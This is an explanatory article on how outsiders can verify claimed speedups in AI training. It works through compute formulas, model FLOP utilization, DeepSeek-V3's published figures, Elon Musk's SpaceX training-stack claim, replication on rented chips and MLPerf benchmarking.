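# How outsiders can check claimed speedups in AI training

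## What a claimed training speedup says

Training is the stage of building an AI model in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text or other data well. Training a large language model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A training speedup is the time or compute that a baseline needs to reach a stated result, divided by what the new method needs to reach the same result. The baseline is the older code, settings and hardware used for comparison, and the developer usually picks it. Some developers claim to need fewer days, some claim to need fewer or weaker chips (as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its V3 model), and others claim to process more data per second. Outsiders can read the announcement but seldom have access to the computers used for training.

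Forecasters collect claimed training speedups as evidence on algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that this efficiency grows about 3× a year, and adds that automated AI research could raise that rate. Forecasters can therefore use a speedup both as a data point on algorithmic progress and, if an AI system wrote the faster code, as a sign of how much AI already accelerates AI research.

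### How a training run works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training step uses a batch of tokens, typically 4 to 60 million for recent models according to *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's open handbook on training with many chips. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token, and a single number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then computes the gradients, which show the direction to move each parameter to lower the loss. Finally, a rule called the optimizer uses the gradients to update the parameters.

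Training a large model on one chip would take centuries, so engineers spread the work across many. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, then the chips average their gradients so that all copies stay identical. Models too big for one chip's memory must also be split, by layers or within layers, which adds traffic between chips. The links between chips, called the interconnect, are much faster inside a server than between servers. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) used a cluster of Nvidia A100 chips in which NVLink carried 600 gigabytes per second inside a server and InfiniBand carried 200 gigabits, or 25 gigabytes, per second between servers. The gradients of a 13-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, fill 26 gigabytes, so sending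 one copy takes about a second over a single InfiniBand link and about a twentieth of a second over NVLink. Good training code hides much of this delay by sending the gradients of some layers while the chip is still computing those of others.

Each chip runs kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A kernel can be slow even when its arithmetic is trivial, because moving numbers between the chip's large, slow memory and its small, fast memory takes time. According to Google DeepMind's online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* (2025), a chip may reach only a tenth of its rated speed for this reason. Programmers respond by fusing several operations into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate numbers in fast memory. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, does this and still computes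 the exact result. Optimizing even a minor operation can have a large effect on a whole run. When Hagemann and colleagues used an optimized kernel for a rescaling step between layers, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that went into the model rose by up to 14 percentage points.

Better kernels raise throughput, the training data processed per second, usually measured in tokens per second per chip. Developers ultimately want a short time to target, the wall-clock time until the model reaches a fixed quality, such as a given loss on text held out of training. A change can improve one of these measures without improving the other. Rounding numbers more coarsely speeds up each step, but if the rounding errors make learning less efficient, the model needs more steps. An improved optimizer can reduce the number of steps while adding work to each one. A claim about throughput alone omits how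 many tokens the model needs to reach the target.

### From parameters and tokens to days

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the counting rule that almost everyone now uses. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, hence:

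training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, and its method page, *Estimation*, counts only the sub-networks in use.

The rule is an approximation, and its users do not all count the same parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, while the later "Chinchilla" study of how to divide compute between model size and data included them. Input and output vocabulary tables together make up about 3% of the parameters in Meta's Llama 3 70B, but a much larger share in very small models. The rule also omits the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with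 the length of the text. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) gives a fuller formula, which adds 12 × layers × attention heads × head size × sequence length per token. For Llama 3 70B, this raises the estimate by about 8% at 4,096 tokens and about 60% at 32,768, so checking a claim about training on long documents requires the fuller formula.

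To turn compute into time one must know how fast the chips really work. Manufacturers publish a peak rate for each chip, and it depends on precision, the number of bits used for each value. An A100 peaks at 156 trillion FLOP per second in its usual fast mode for 32-bit values and at 312 trillion in BF16, a 16-bit format. Real training falls well short of the peak. Model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Google researchers introduced in their 2022 paper on the PaLM language model, is the share of the peak rate that goes into the operations the model requires:

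MFU = tokens per second per chip × FLOP per token / peak FLOP per second

Rearranging the standard estimate of compute from chip-time, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues state as time × chips × peak rate × utilization, gives the second formula:

run time = compute / (number of chips × peak rate × MFU)

The textbook's chapter *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* works through both for Llama 3 70B and about 15 trillion tokens. The compute is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chapter assumes an MFU of 40% on 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips, each with a peak of 4.59 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The run would then take 3.8 million seconds, or 44 days. Each chip would process about 440 tokens per second. With batches of about 4 million tokens, the cluster would complete roughly one step per second.

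Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at 30–50%, but published percentages are not always comparable. The "GPU utilization" shown by monitoring tools is the fraction of time the chip is running any kernel, however inefficiently. Enskat and Wiesner measured both this figure and MFU on six types of GPU. On an AMD MI210, GPU utilization was 100% at every batch size, while MFU was only about 1% with a batch of one sequence. Another measure, hardware FLOP utilization, counts operations that the software repeats to save memory. MFU excludes them because they don't advance the training. MFU also depends on the period over which it is measured. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives 21% for steady running but 18% averaged over all executed steps, because each restart was followed by a slow warm-up. Using the higher figure in the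 run-time formula would make the predicted run one-seventh too short.

### Three factors, and what they are worth

For two runs on the same number of chips, dividing one run time by the other splits any speedup into three ratios:

speedup = (new peak rate / old peak rate) × (new MFU / old MFU) × (old compute / new compute)

These correspond to faster chips, better use of the chips, and algorithms that need less compute for the same result. Lower precision counts as faster chips, even on the same hardware, because it raises the peak rate. The number of chips is not in the formula, because a developer who rents four times as many and finishes in a quarter of the time uses the same number of chip-hours.

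The factors differ in how much they can improve. A chip's peak rate is on its data sheet. Better use of the chips is limited by that rate, so a run at 40% MFU can gain at most another 2.5×. A table Google published to promote its TPU v4 chips lists an MFU of 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 46% for PaLM, a ratio of 2.2, though the two models also differed in design. Across 22 models with utilization estimates, Epoch AI found that utilization rose only about 1.1× a year, while chip speed rose 1.4×. Algorithms have no comparable known limit, so forecasters care most about them, and misattributed gains do the most damage there.

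Suppose a developer trains a 13-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, using 1,000 chips with a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second at 30% MFU. The run uses 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP and takes 60 days. A year later, the developer has 1,000 chips with twice the peak rate, improved kernels that raise MFU to 45%, and a new optimizer that lets the model reach the same loss after 3 trillion tokens. The combined gain is 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6, so the run takes 10 days and the claim "six times faster" is true as stated.

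Now suppose an outsider retrains with the old optimizer, tunes its learning rate (the size of each update), and finds that it too reaches the target after 3 trillion tokens. The factor of 2 credited to the new optimizer then disappears. If free kernels available at the time of the first run would also have brought the old chips to 45%, the only remaining speedup comes from the new hardware.

| Run on 1,000 chips | Tokens to target | Peak rate per chip (FLOP/s) | MFU | Days | Speedup of the new run |
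|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old run, as published | 6 trillion | 300 trillion | 30% | 60 | 6× |
| Old run, learning rate tuned | 3 trillion | 300 trillion | 30% | 30 | 3× |
| Old run, tuned, with free kernels | 3 trillion | 300 trillion | 45% | 20 | 2× |
| New run | 3 trillion | 600 trillion | 45% | 10 | – |

The new run is the same in every comparison. In this case, the correct amount of algorithmic progress to record is zero. At the usual rate of 3× a year, a forecaster who counted the whole 6× would record about 20 months of progress, and one who counted only the 2× that the developer credited to the optimizer would record under 8 months.

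Weak baselines like this are common in research papers. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer, with ten alternatives, tuning the settings of all eleven. Speedups of 1.4× to 2× had been claimed for many of the alternatives. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training of a 100-million-parameter model up to 2× faster, as large a gain as had been claimed for most of the new methods. No alternative was more than 1.4× faster than the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1×. The researchers measured speedup in tokens rather than time, reasoning that good code keeps the extra work per step of the best alternatives below 10%. But when the speedup in tokens is only 1.1×, an overhead near 10% would leave almost no saving in time. The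 ranking of two optimizers could also flip late in training, so a comparison halfway through may favor the wrong one.

Some of the gain remains in a fair comparison. In the same 1.2-billion-parameter setting, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports a 20–30% gain for a newer variant. That result doesn't show how much of the gain would remain in a commercial model, which may be hundreds of times larger. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that should be tuned for a strong AdamW baseline, including learning rate, batch size and precision. It also recommends a comparable tuning budget for both optimizers. If an announcement gives neither the settings nor the budget, readers can't tell from it whether the baseline was well tuned.

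The three ratios above multiply exactly because they come from the same two runs, but multiplying gains that were measured separately can give the wrong total. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a series of well-known algorithmic improvements one at a time and then together. The product of the separate gains was 21.7×, while the combined gain was 7.9×. The size of a gain also depended on the loss target. The transformer, the design behind current language models, needed about 8× less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a lax target and 29× less to reach a strict one. These were tiny models, with under 30 million parameters, so the exact figures will not carry over to large ones. The results are still a good reason to ask at what scale, and against which older algorithm, a speedup was measured.

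### Four questions to put to a claim

An outsider can ask four different things about an announced speedup, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. Is the claim physically possible? In the invented example, 10 days implies an MFU of 45%, which is ordinary. Had the developer announced 4 days, the implied MFU would be 113%, and at least one of the published numbers would have to be wrong.
2. Can someone else repeat it? An independent team may run the released code, test or rewrite the kernels, or simulate the cluster. Success shows that the method can deliver the speedup under the conditions of the test.
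3. Did it happen as described? A method can work perfectly well although the developer's own run went differently, for instance because it took more tokens than the announcement gives or started from an existing model. Settling this takes evidence about that particular run, much of which only the developer holds.
4. On which chips did it happen? The run-time formula contains the number of chips and their peak rate only as a product. At the same MFU, 1,000 chips of 600 trillion FLOP per second and 2,000 chips of 300 trillion both finish the example in 10 days, so a plausible run time cannot tell an outsider which of the two clusters the developer used.

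## Checking the published figures by arithmetic

Anyone can also use the run-time formula in reverse, to compute from the published run time how fast each chip must have worked. DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known subject of such a check, because DeepSeek disclosed an unusual amount and many people didn't believe it. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, Hopper chips that exchange data more slowly than the H100 to comply with export rules. Pre-training, the long first stage on general text, used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Amid the publicity, many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost of training, and Epoch AI then went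 through the numbers.

### DeepSeek-V3, step by step

The calculation takes three lines:

compute = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

chip-time = 2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds

speed per chip = 3.3 × 10²⁴ / 9.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

Dividing the GPU-hours by 2,048 chips gives 54 days, which agrees with DeepSeek's "less than two months".

Outsiders can confirm the figure of 37 billion active parameters per token because DeepSeek released the model. Epoch AI multiplied out the dimensions in the model's configuration file and found about 654 billion parameters in the "routed" experts, sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. Each token uses 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, so about 20 billion of those parameters are active. Every token also uses most of the model's other 17 billion parameters, which brings the total to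 37 billion. Outsiders cannot check the token count this way and have to take DeepSeek's word for it.

Converting the speed into a utilization requires the chip's peak rate, and the result depends on which version of the chip is assumed. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, a plug-in card with a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in FP8, an 8-bit number format. That gives an MFU of 23%. DeepSeek's engineers later said they use the faster SXM version, which mounts directly on the server's board. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports utilization figures for the cluster that imply a peak of about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in BF16, and FP8 doubles that in theory.

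| Assumed peak | FLOP per second | Implied MFU |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe card, FP8 (Epoch AI's assumption) | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 23% |
| PCIe card, BF16 | 0.75 × 10¹⁵ | 46% |
| SXM module, FP8 | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 17% |
| SXM module, BF16 | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 35% |

All four rows describe the same run. DeepSeek performed most matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept some sensitive operations, including attention, in higher precision, so the limit for its chips lies between the two SXM peaks. The run's utilization is within the 30–50% typical of large training runs when measured against the BF16 peak, but low when measured against the FP8 peak. Neither comparison suggests that DeepSeek claimed more work than its chips could do, because 2,048 SXM modules running at the full FP8 rate would need just over nine days for this amount of compute, and DeepSeek took 54.

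Zhao and colleagues report an MFU of 38.9%, while the table has 35%, because they count more operations per token. The simple rule gives 222 billion FLOP per token. Their count is about 250 billion, because it includes the work of comparing tokens with one another in sequences of 4,096 tokens. They report that the cluster processes 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 per second per chip. Multiplying 1,540 by 250 billion gives 385 trillion FLOP per second, which matches the speed they report. They also give a looser MFU of 43.7%, which counts comparisons of every token with every other one, although the model only compares a token with those before it.

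The outside estimate of the speed per chip was about 11% below DeepSeek's figure. The MFU percentages differ far more (23% against 39%), mainly because the two calculations divide by different peak speeds. An MFU is nearly useless for comparison unless the chip version and number format are stated.

DeepSeek supplied the figures on both sides of this comparison, so the match shows only that they are consistent with each other. The 2.664 million GPU-hours may also not be a metered total. The report gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2,664,000. The later daily rate leads to the same 54 days. DeepSeek probably multiplied a steady speed by the number of tokens, in which case the total may leave out time lost to broken hardware and restarts. The company says that training was stable and that it never had to return to an earlier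 checkpoint, so the loss may have been small. If interruptions had lowered the average MFU by a seventh, as in the Beam run, the true total would be about 3.1 million GPU-hours.

### Could the network keep up?

Epoch AI thought the run's modest utilization raised the question of why it had needed so many GPU-hours, whereas the sceptics had asked why it needed so few. It attributed the high figure to communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's routed experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so almost every token had to travel to other chips and back in every layer that has experts.

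The traffic is easy to estimate. A token travels as a list of 7,168 numbers, at two bytes each, to 8 experts in each of 58 layers:

2 × 7,168 × 8 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 10²⁰ bytes

Suppose all of it crosses the InfiniBand links between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip:

10²⁰ / (2,048 × 50 billion) ≈ 11 days 7 hours

This covers only sending data to the experts in the forward pass. Their results also have to come back, and the backward pass needs its own transfers. Four transfers of equal size would take 45 days, and Epoch AI, which allowed more for the return, concluded that communication alone could easily take longer than the whole 55-day run. If the chips communicate first and then compute, that leaves no time for the arithmetic, so the published figures are possible only if DeepSeek found a way around the problem.

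DeepSeek's reports describe several measures for reducing transfer time, and an outsider can calculate the effect of most of them. DeepSeek placed the experts in groups, one group to a server, and restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, so it makes at most four crossings instead of eight, and then reaches the individual chips over NVLink, which is more than three times as fast. DeepSeek also sent data to the experts in FP8, which uses one byte per number. Together these changes cut the time for this first transfer from 11.3 days to 2.8. The results come back at two bytes per number, which takes 5.7 days. If the backward pass takes as long as the forward pass, the total is 17 days, or 21 at the 40 gigabytes per second that Zhao and colleagues consider realistic for these links.

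Three weeks of traffic is still a lot to add to a 54-day run, and DeepSeek's own estimate is less favorable, with a ratio of computation to communication of about 1:1. DeepSeek's chips form a pipeline in which each group holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. To reduce the delay from communication, DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches in from both ends and pairs a forward step on one batch with a backward step on another, so the chips compute for one while data for the other is in transit. If the overlap is complete, communication adds almost nothing to the run time, while at a ratio of 1:1 a run with no overlap would take about twice as long.

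The measures add overhead, which helps to explain the modest MFU. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's processing units for moving data. In the timings that Zhao and colleagues published, a training step lasts 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds when the chips are idle because of gaps in the pipeline.

This check is more demanding than the one on compute, because it shows which parts of the method have to work for the claim to be true. The limit of four servers is part of the model's design, and DeepSeek has released its communication kernels, so outsiders don't have to take either on trust. Arithmetic can't show whether the overlap was as complete in the real run as DeepSeek says.

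### How much software alone can gain

MFU can't exceed 100%. For a fixed algorithm on the same chips, at the same precision, this puts a ceiling on what better code can do:

maximum speedup from software = 1 / baseline MFU

A developer at 10% MFU can gain at most 10×. This ceiling is accurate only if the MFU is. DeepSeek-V3's 385 trillion FLOP per second is about a fifth of the chip's FP8 peak, which leaves room for a gain of 5×. DeepSeek reports an MFU of 39%, but that is relative to the BF16 peak. Someone who missed this would calculate a ceiling of 2.6× and might wrongly dismiss a claim of 3×. If the operation count includes token comparisons that the model doesn't need, a program can also appear to exceed the ceiling just by skipping them.

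The practical limit is lower because no real training code reaches 100%. Costello (2026), in *xAI and 10X Training*, claims more than 80% for software from his company, Ceramic, but the published example is an 8-billion-parameter model on eight Blackwell chips, which avoids nearly all the network problems of a large run. The Information quotes a researcher at one big developer as saying that most big developers find it hard to get past 40%. On those figures, a team that starts at 20% can hope for a 2× speedup, or perhaps 4× with exceptional code on an easy model.

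Costello also warns that MFU is easy to raise in ways that don't help. Larger batches make the matrix multiplications more efficient and reduce the traffic per token, but past a certain size each extra token in the batch improves the model very little. Throughput then goes up while the time to target stays the same or increases.

### Elon Musk's order of magnitude

In late May 2026 Elon Musk posted on X that SpaceX had almost finished the first version of its own training stack, the software that runs a training job from end to end. SpaceX was writing it in C, a language that gives programmers close control of the hardware, for a cluster of 220,000 Nvidia GB300s. He put the "potential speed improvement vs JAX for large training runs" at "over an order of magnitude". JAX is Google's machine learning framework. Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) reports that Musk confirmed the stack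 would train Grok v5, the next language model from his AI company xAI.

The post, which Costello reproduces, doesn't give a model, number format or baseline speed, and the word "potential" makes the claim a forecast rather than a measurement. Outsiders can still calculate the highest MFU that the JAX baseline could have had if the new stack is ten times faster, and the table gives the results. In the last two rows, the baseline uses 16-bit numbers.

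| Change in number format | MFU of the new stack | Highest possible baseline MFU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| None | 80% | 8% |
| None | 40% | 4% |
| 16-bit to 8-bit, doubling the peak | 40% | 8% |
| 16-bit to 4-bit, if that quadruples the peak | 40% | 16% |

Costello, who sells a competing product, made the same argument the day after the first reports and concluded that Musk's existing code must run below 8%. He also suggests that SpaceX use low-level programming: dropping the standard frameworks, fusing operations and scheduling each transfer by hand. He roughly estimates that most of these steps would each give a gain of 5 or 10%. If the gains multiply, the total speedup is about 1.5×.

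A baseline below 10% may be plausible. The Information reported that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. From 11%, the largest possible speedup is 9.1×, so even perfect code couldn't deliver "over an order of magnitude" without a change of precision. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* mentions a reported xAI target of 50%, which would be a gain of about 4.5×.

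But the 11% may not be the right baseline. Tom's Hardware attributes the low figure partly to a cluster that mixed chip generations, where fast GB200s finished their share of the work and then waited for slower H100s. Moving to 220,000 identical chips would remove that delay regardless of the software's language. Anyone who compared the old cluster running JAX with the new one running C would therefore credit the code with gains that came from the hardware.

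Better evidence on JAX comes from Nvidia, which published results for training DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s. Mujtaba (2026) reported them in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training* on 22 July, eight weeks after Musk's post. On 256 chips, software changes made JAX nearly ten times faster in six months, bringing it to 1,025 trillion FLOP per second per chip. Nvidia's own training library, Megatron Core, reached 1,648 trillion, which the company calls a world record. These are a vendor's figures for its own products, but they are for a named model on the chip that Musk plans to use.

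The published figures make his claim much more plausible for the older version of JAX than for the July version. The older version must have run at a little over 100 trillion FLOP per second, which is less than 7% of the record 1,648 trillion on the same chip, assuming equal precision. Beating it by an order of magnitude is clearly possible, because Nvidia did so while still using JAX. Ten times the speed of the July version would be 10,250 trillion, more than six times the record. Megatron Core, which Nvidia builds and tunes for its own chips, is only 1.6 times as fast as the July version.

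Musk could reply that his claim concerns large runs. Nvidia's figures go up to 1,024 chips, at which JAX kept 97% of its speed per chip, and the SpaceX cluster is more than 200 times larger. JAX may well scale badly at that size. But if the new stack matched Nvidia's record on all 220,000 chips, a tenfold gain would require JAX to lose 84% of its speed per chip between 256 chips and the full cluster.

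None of this tests the SpaceX stack. Дорошенко's *Прощавай, Python* (in Ukrainian) reports that Musk has since made a further promise, to speed up Grok within three months by moving to C++ and optimizing for the GB300. That promise includes no figures that outsiders could put into the formula. They would need the throughput of both stacks on the same model, chips and number format.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

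People have argued over DeepSeek's most widely repeated number, the dollar cost of training V3, mostly because they had different things in mind. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* adds up 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, which DeepSeek didn't claim to have paid to anyone. If the market price were $3, the same run would cost $8.4 million, with no change in its efficiency.

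The report states in the same paragraph that the sum covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation is a test run with one component changed or removed to see what it contributes.) By the same logic, the sum would also exclude abandoned attempts at the model. Epoch AI notes that its own estimates also leave out staff and overheads. It estimates that the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, but this figure is rough because DeepSeek had not published the batch size for that stage.

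Outsiders can estimate the cost of some of the excluded work. Before using FP8 for V3, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens, and compared the results with BF16. The larger model resembled DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. Training it once takes 6 × 21 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At the V3 run's speed per chip, that is about 100,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000, and the comparison needs two runs. Testing this one design choice therefore cost at least 7% as much as V3's pre-training. DeepSeek tested many other choices, most of them probably on smaller models, and has not published the total cost.

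Both sides of the argument can therefore be right. The final run is the right figure for estimating how much compute a known recipe needs and for tracking algorithmic efficiency, as long as it is compared only with the final runs of other models. The cost of becoming a company that can train such a model also includes research, salaries and chips, which DeepSeek would have had to buy, or rent for much longer than 54 days. Critics who cite the size of DeepSeek's chip fleet are talking about this larger total. Comparing DeepSeek's final run with another company's entire budget, as was common in early 2025, is misleading.

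### What survives the arithmetic

A claim that implies an MFU above 100% or a software-only gain above the ceiling must be wrong, however clever the engineering. The communication estimate is weaker evidence because it rules out only one way of doing the job, and the developer can respond by describing another.

A possible result proves much less, because the check can miss large errors. At the full FP8 rate of the SXM modules, DeepSeek's 2.664 million GPU-hours would be enough for 85 trillion tokens. DeepSeek could have trained on twice as many tokens as it reported, and the implied MFU would still be only 35% of that peak. The check also can't detect some substitutions of hardware. Zhao and colleagues describe the H800 as similar to the H100 except for slower NVLink and slower arithmetic in a 64-bit format that language models don't use, so the compute calculation comes out the same for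 either chip.

The arithmetic also doesn't explain why a model performs well for its compute. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scores well below it on benchmarks, which made some people doubt DeepSeek-V3's figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI attributes the gap to DeepSeek's better architecture and perhaps better data. That is plausible, but the same gap would appear if DeepSeek had left some of the training out of its account. A developer who wanted to deceive could also produce consistent figures by choosing a token count and a cluster, assuming an MFU of 35%, and publishing the run time that the formula gives.

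## Running the training on the same hardware

A developer's reported figures can be consistent with each other even if the run never took place. An outsider who trains the model again on the same type of chip gets measurements that don't depend on the developer's word. This test is cheap for small models but soon becomes too expensive for large ones. At any size, the tester has to allow for random variation, because two runs of the same code rarely take exactly the same time to reach a target.

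### Getting the chips

The simplest way to get the same hardware is to rent it. Willison (2026) quotes an example from January 2026 in which three hours on a server with eight H100s cost about $73, or $24 an hour. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed a few training steps on various machines and multiplied to estimate how long each would need to retrain published models with their original settings. They estimated that a server with eight H100s would need about 4 days for a model with 1 billion parameters and 32 days for one with 6.9 billion. At $24 an hour, one run would cost roughly $2,300 for the smaller model and $18,000 for the larger.

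Most academics rely on their university's own machines. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics in April 2024, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. They could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, the newest type at the time, and 41% couldn't run a job across several servers. Academics limited to one server can test a new optimizer on a small model, but not a claim about traffic between servers. Public computing programmes provide some of the missing hardware. A Swiss respondent expected 10,000 H100s to become available soon to all Swiss universities.

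Manufacturers also lend chips. Google's TPU Research Cloud, for example, supported the optimizer comparison by Wen and colleagues. They used 128 small TPUs, which they considered roughly equivalent to 12 H100s.

### A side-by-side test

With the chips in hand, the tester trains with the baseline and the new method under the same conditions.

1. Fix the software. The framework, the drivers and the communication library all affect speed, so both methods must run on identical versions. Testers usually ensure this with a container, a file that packages a program with its libraries. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small model quickly, a newer version of the PyTorch framework once cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes.
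2. Run the baseline first and compare it with its published time. If it is much slower than the developer's, the tester should find out why before going on.
3. Give both methods the same amount of tuning, since a weak baseline inflates the speedup. Khandelwal and colleagues timed many combinations of memory-saving settings that leave the training recipe unchanged. On average, the best combination was 2.3 times as fast as the median one and 4.7 times as fast as the worst.
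4. Decide when the clock starts. Before the first step, software may spend minutes compiling, which means translating the program into efficient code for the chip. That hardly matters in a run of several weeks, but in a short test it can take longer than the training.
5. Train several times with each method, alternating between them on the same machine so that a slow chip or a busy network affects both. Use a different seed each time. The seed is the number from which the software derives its random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters.

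Each run ends when the model reaches the target loss. The measured speedup is the baseline's average time divided by the new method's average time.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the time to target has a standard deviation of s between runs, expressed as a percentage of the average. The difference between two averages, each over n runs, then has a standard deviation of s × √(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level, the gain must be about 2.8 times that large. Solving for n gives

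runs per method ≈ 16 × (s / gain)²

where the gain is the percentage of time saved.

*Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic example of how much training runs vary. It reports 20 reference runs of a benchmark in which a single server with eight AMD chips trains a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Nine runs reached the target after 172,032 samples of text, ten after 184,320 and one after 196,608, which gives a standard deviation of 4% of the average. A typical run on AMD's MI355X chips takes about 96 minutes.

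| Time saved by the new method | Runs per method | Server time for both methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 10 hours |
| 5% | 11 | 35 hours |
| 2% | 64 | 8.5 days |
| 1% | 256 | 34 days |

The formula slightly underestimates how many runs are needed when that number is small, so five per method is a safer minimum than three. With one run each, two equally fast methods would appear to differ by more than 5.7% in about a third of all tests. Part of the noise comes from the benchmark's design. The software measures the loss only once every 12,288 samples, so a run that just misses the target has to continue for another 7% of its length.

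Testers can save many runs if a change affects only the speed of the code. The model then needs the same number of samples as before, so they can compare only throughput, which usually varies much less between runs. They still have to confirm that the change doesn't affect learning.

### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training is a set of industry benchmarks run on these principles. The consortium MLCommons specifies a model, a dataset and a quality target for each benchmark, and companies submit the time their systems take to reach the target. Dell Technologies, a participant, explains that systems aren't ranked by throughput because anyone can raise it by enlarging the batch. In the Closed division, all entrants must use the same model and training method as the reference code, so a better time has to come from the chips or from how well the software uses them. New optimizers and model designs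 belong in the Open division.

The required number of runs depends on how much the results vary and how much each run costs. In an older round that Dell Technologies describes, it ranged from 5 for image classification to 40 for a medical imaging task. The Llama benchmark requires 10, and the entrant drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the other 8. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining variation at roughly 2.5 to 5%, so a 2% lead over a competitor is little evidence of a faster system.

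An entry could also be fast because its model needed suspiciously few training samples. To catch this, MLCommons publishes reference convergence points, which record how many samples the reference code needs at a given batch size, and a program compares each entry with them. In AMD's example, the reference average is 178,859 samples and AMD's own average is 178,144. The difference of 0.4% is within the 3% that the program allows, so the entry passes, but AMD has to multiply its time by 1.004 to remove the advantage.

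Entrants hand in their code and logs, and other entrants examine them before publication. Competitors have the knowledge and the motive to find mistakes, so this review is probably stricter than peer review of most academic papers. An audit, in which someone inspects the machine or repeats the job on it, gives stronger evidence than this review of documents.

AMD lets anyone with the right chips do much of this for its own results, using instructions from Arunachalam and colleagues. The user downloads AMD's container and the data, loads the settings file for their chip, starts ten runs with one command and passes the logs to the checking program. The score for the Llama benchmark on eight MI355X chips should be about 100 minutes, and AMD's official result was 99.71 minutes.

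Even without the chips, a reader can check that AMD's published numbers are consistent. The run in the sample log reached the target after only 172,032 samples, which helps explain why its time of 95.9 minutes seems too fast. Scaling that time up to AMD's average of 178,144 samples and applying the correction factor gives 99.7 minutes. AMD has since published similar instructions for v6.0, the June 2026 round.

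### DeepSeek-V3 in two minutes

Version 6.0 added a benchmark based on DeepSeek-V3. The fastest entry reached the target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* credits it to the cloud company CoreWeave, which published the result under the title "CoreWeave Trains DeepSeek-V3 in Two Minutes". DeepSeek's own pre-training took 54 days, so the title, taken literally, implies a speedup of more than 38,000×.

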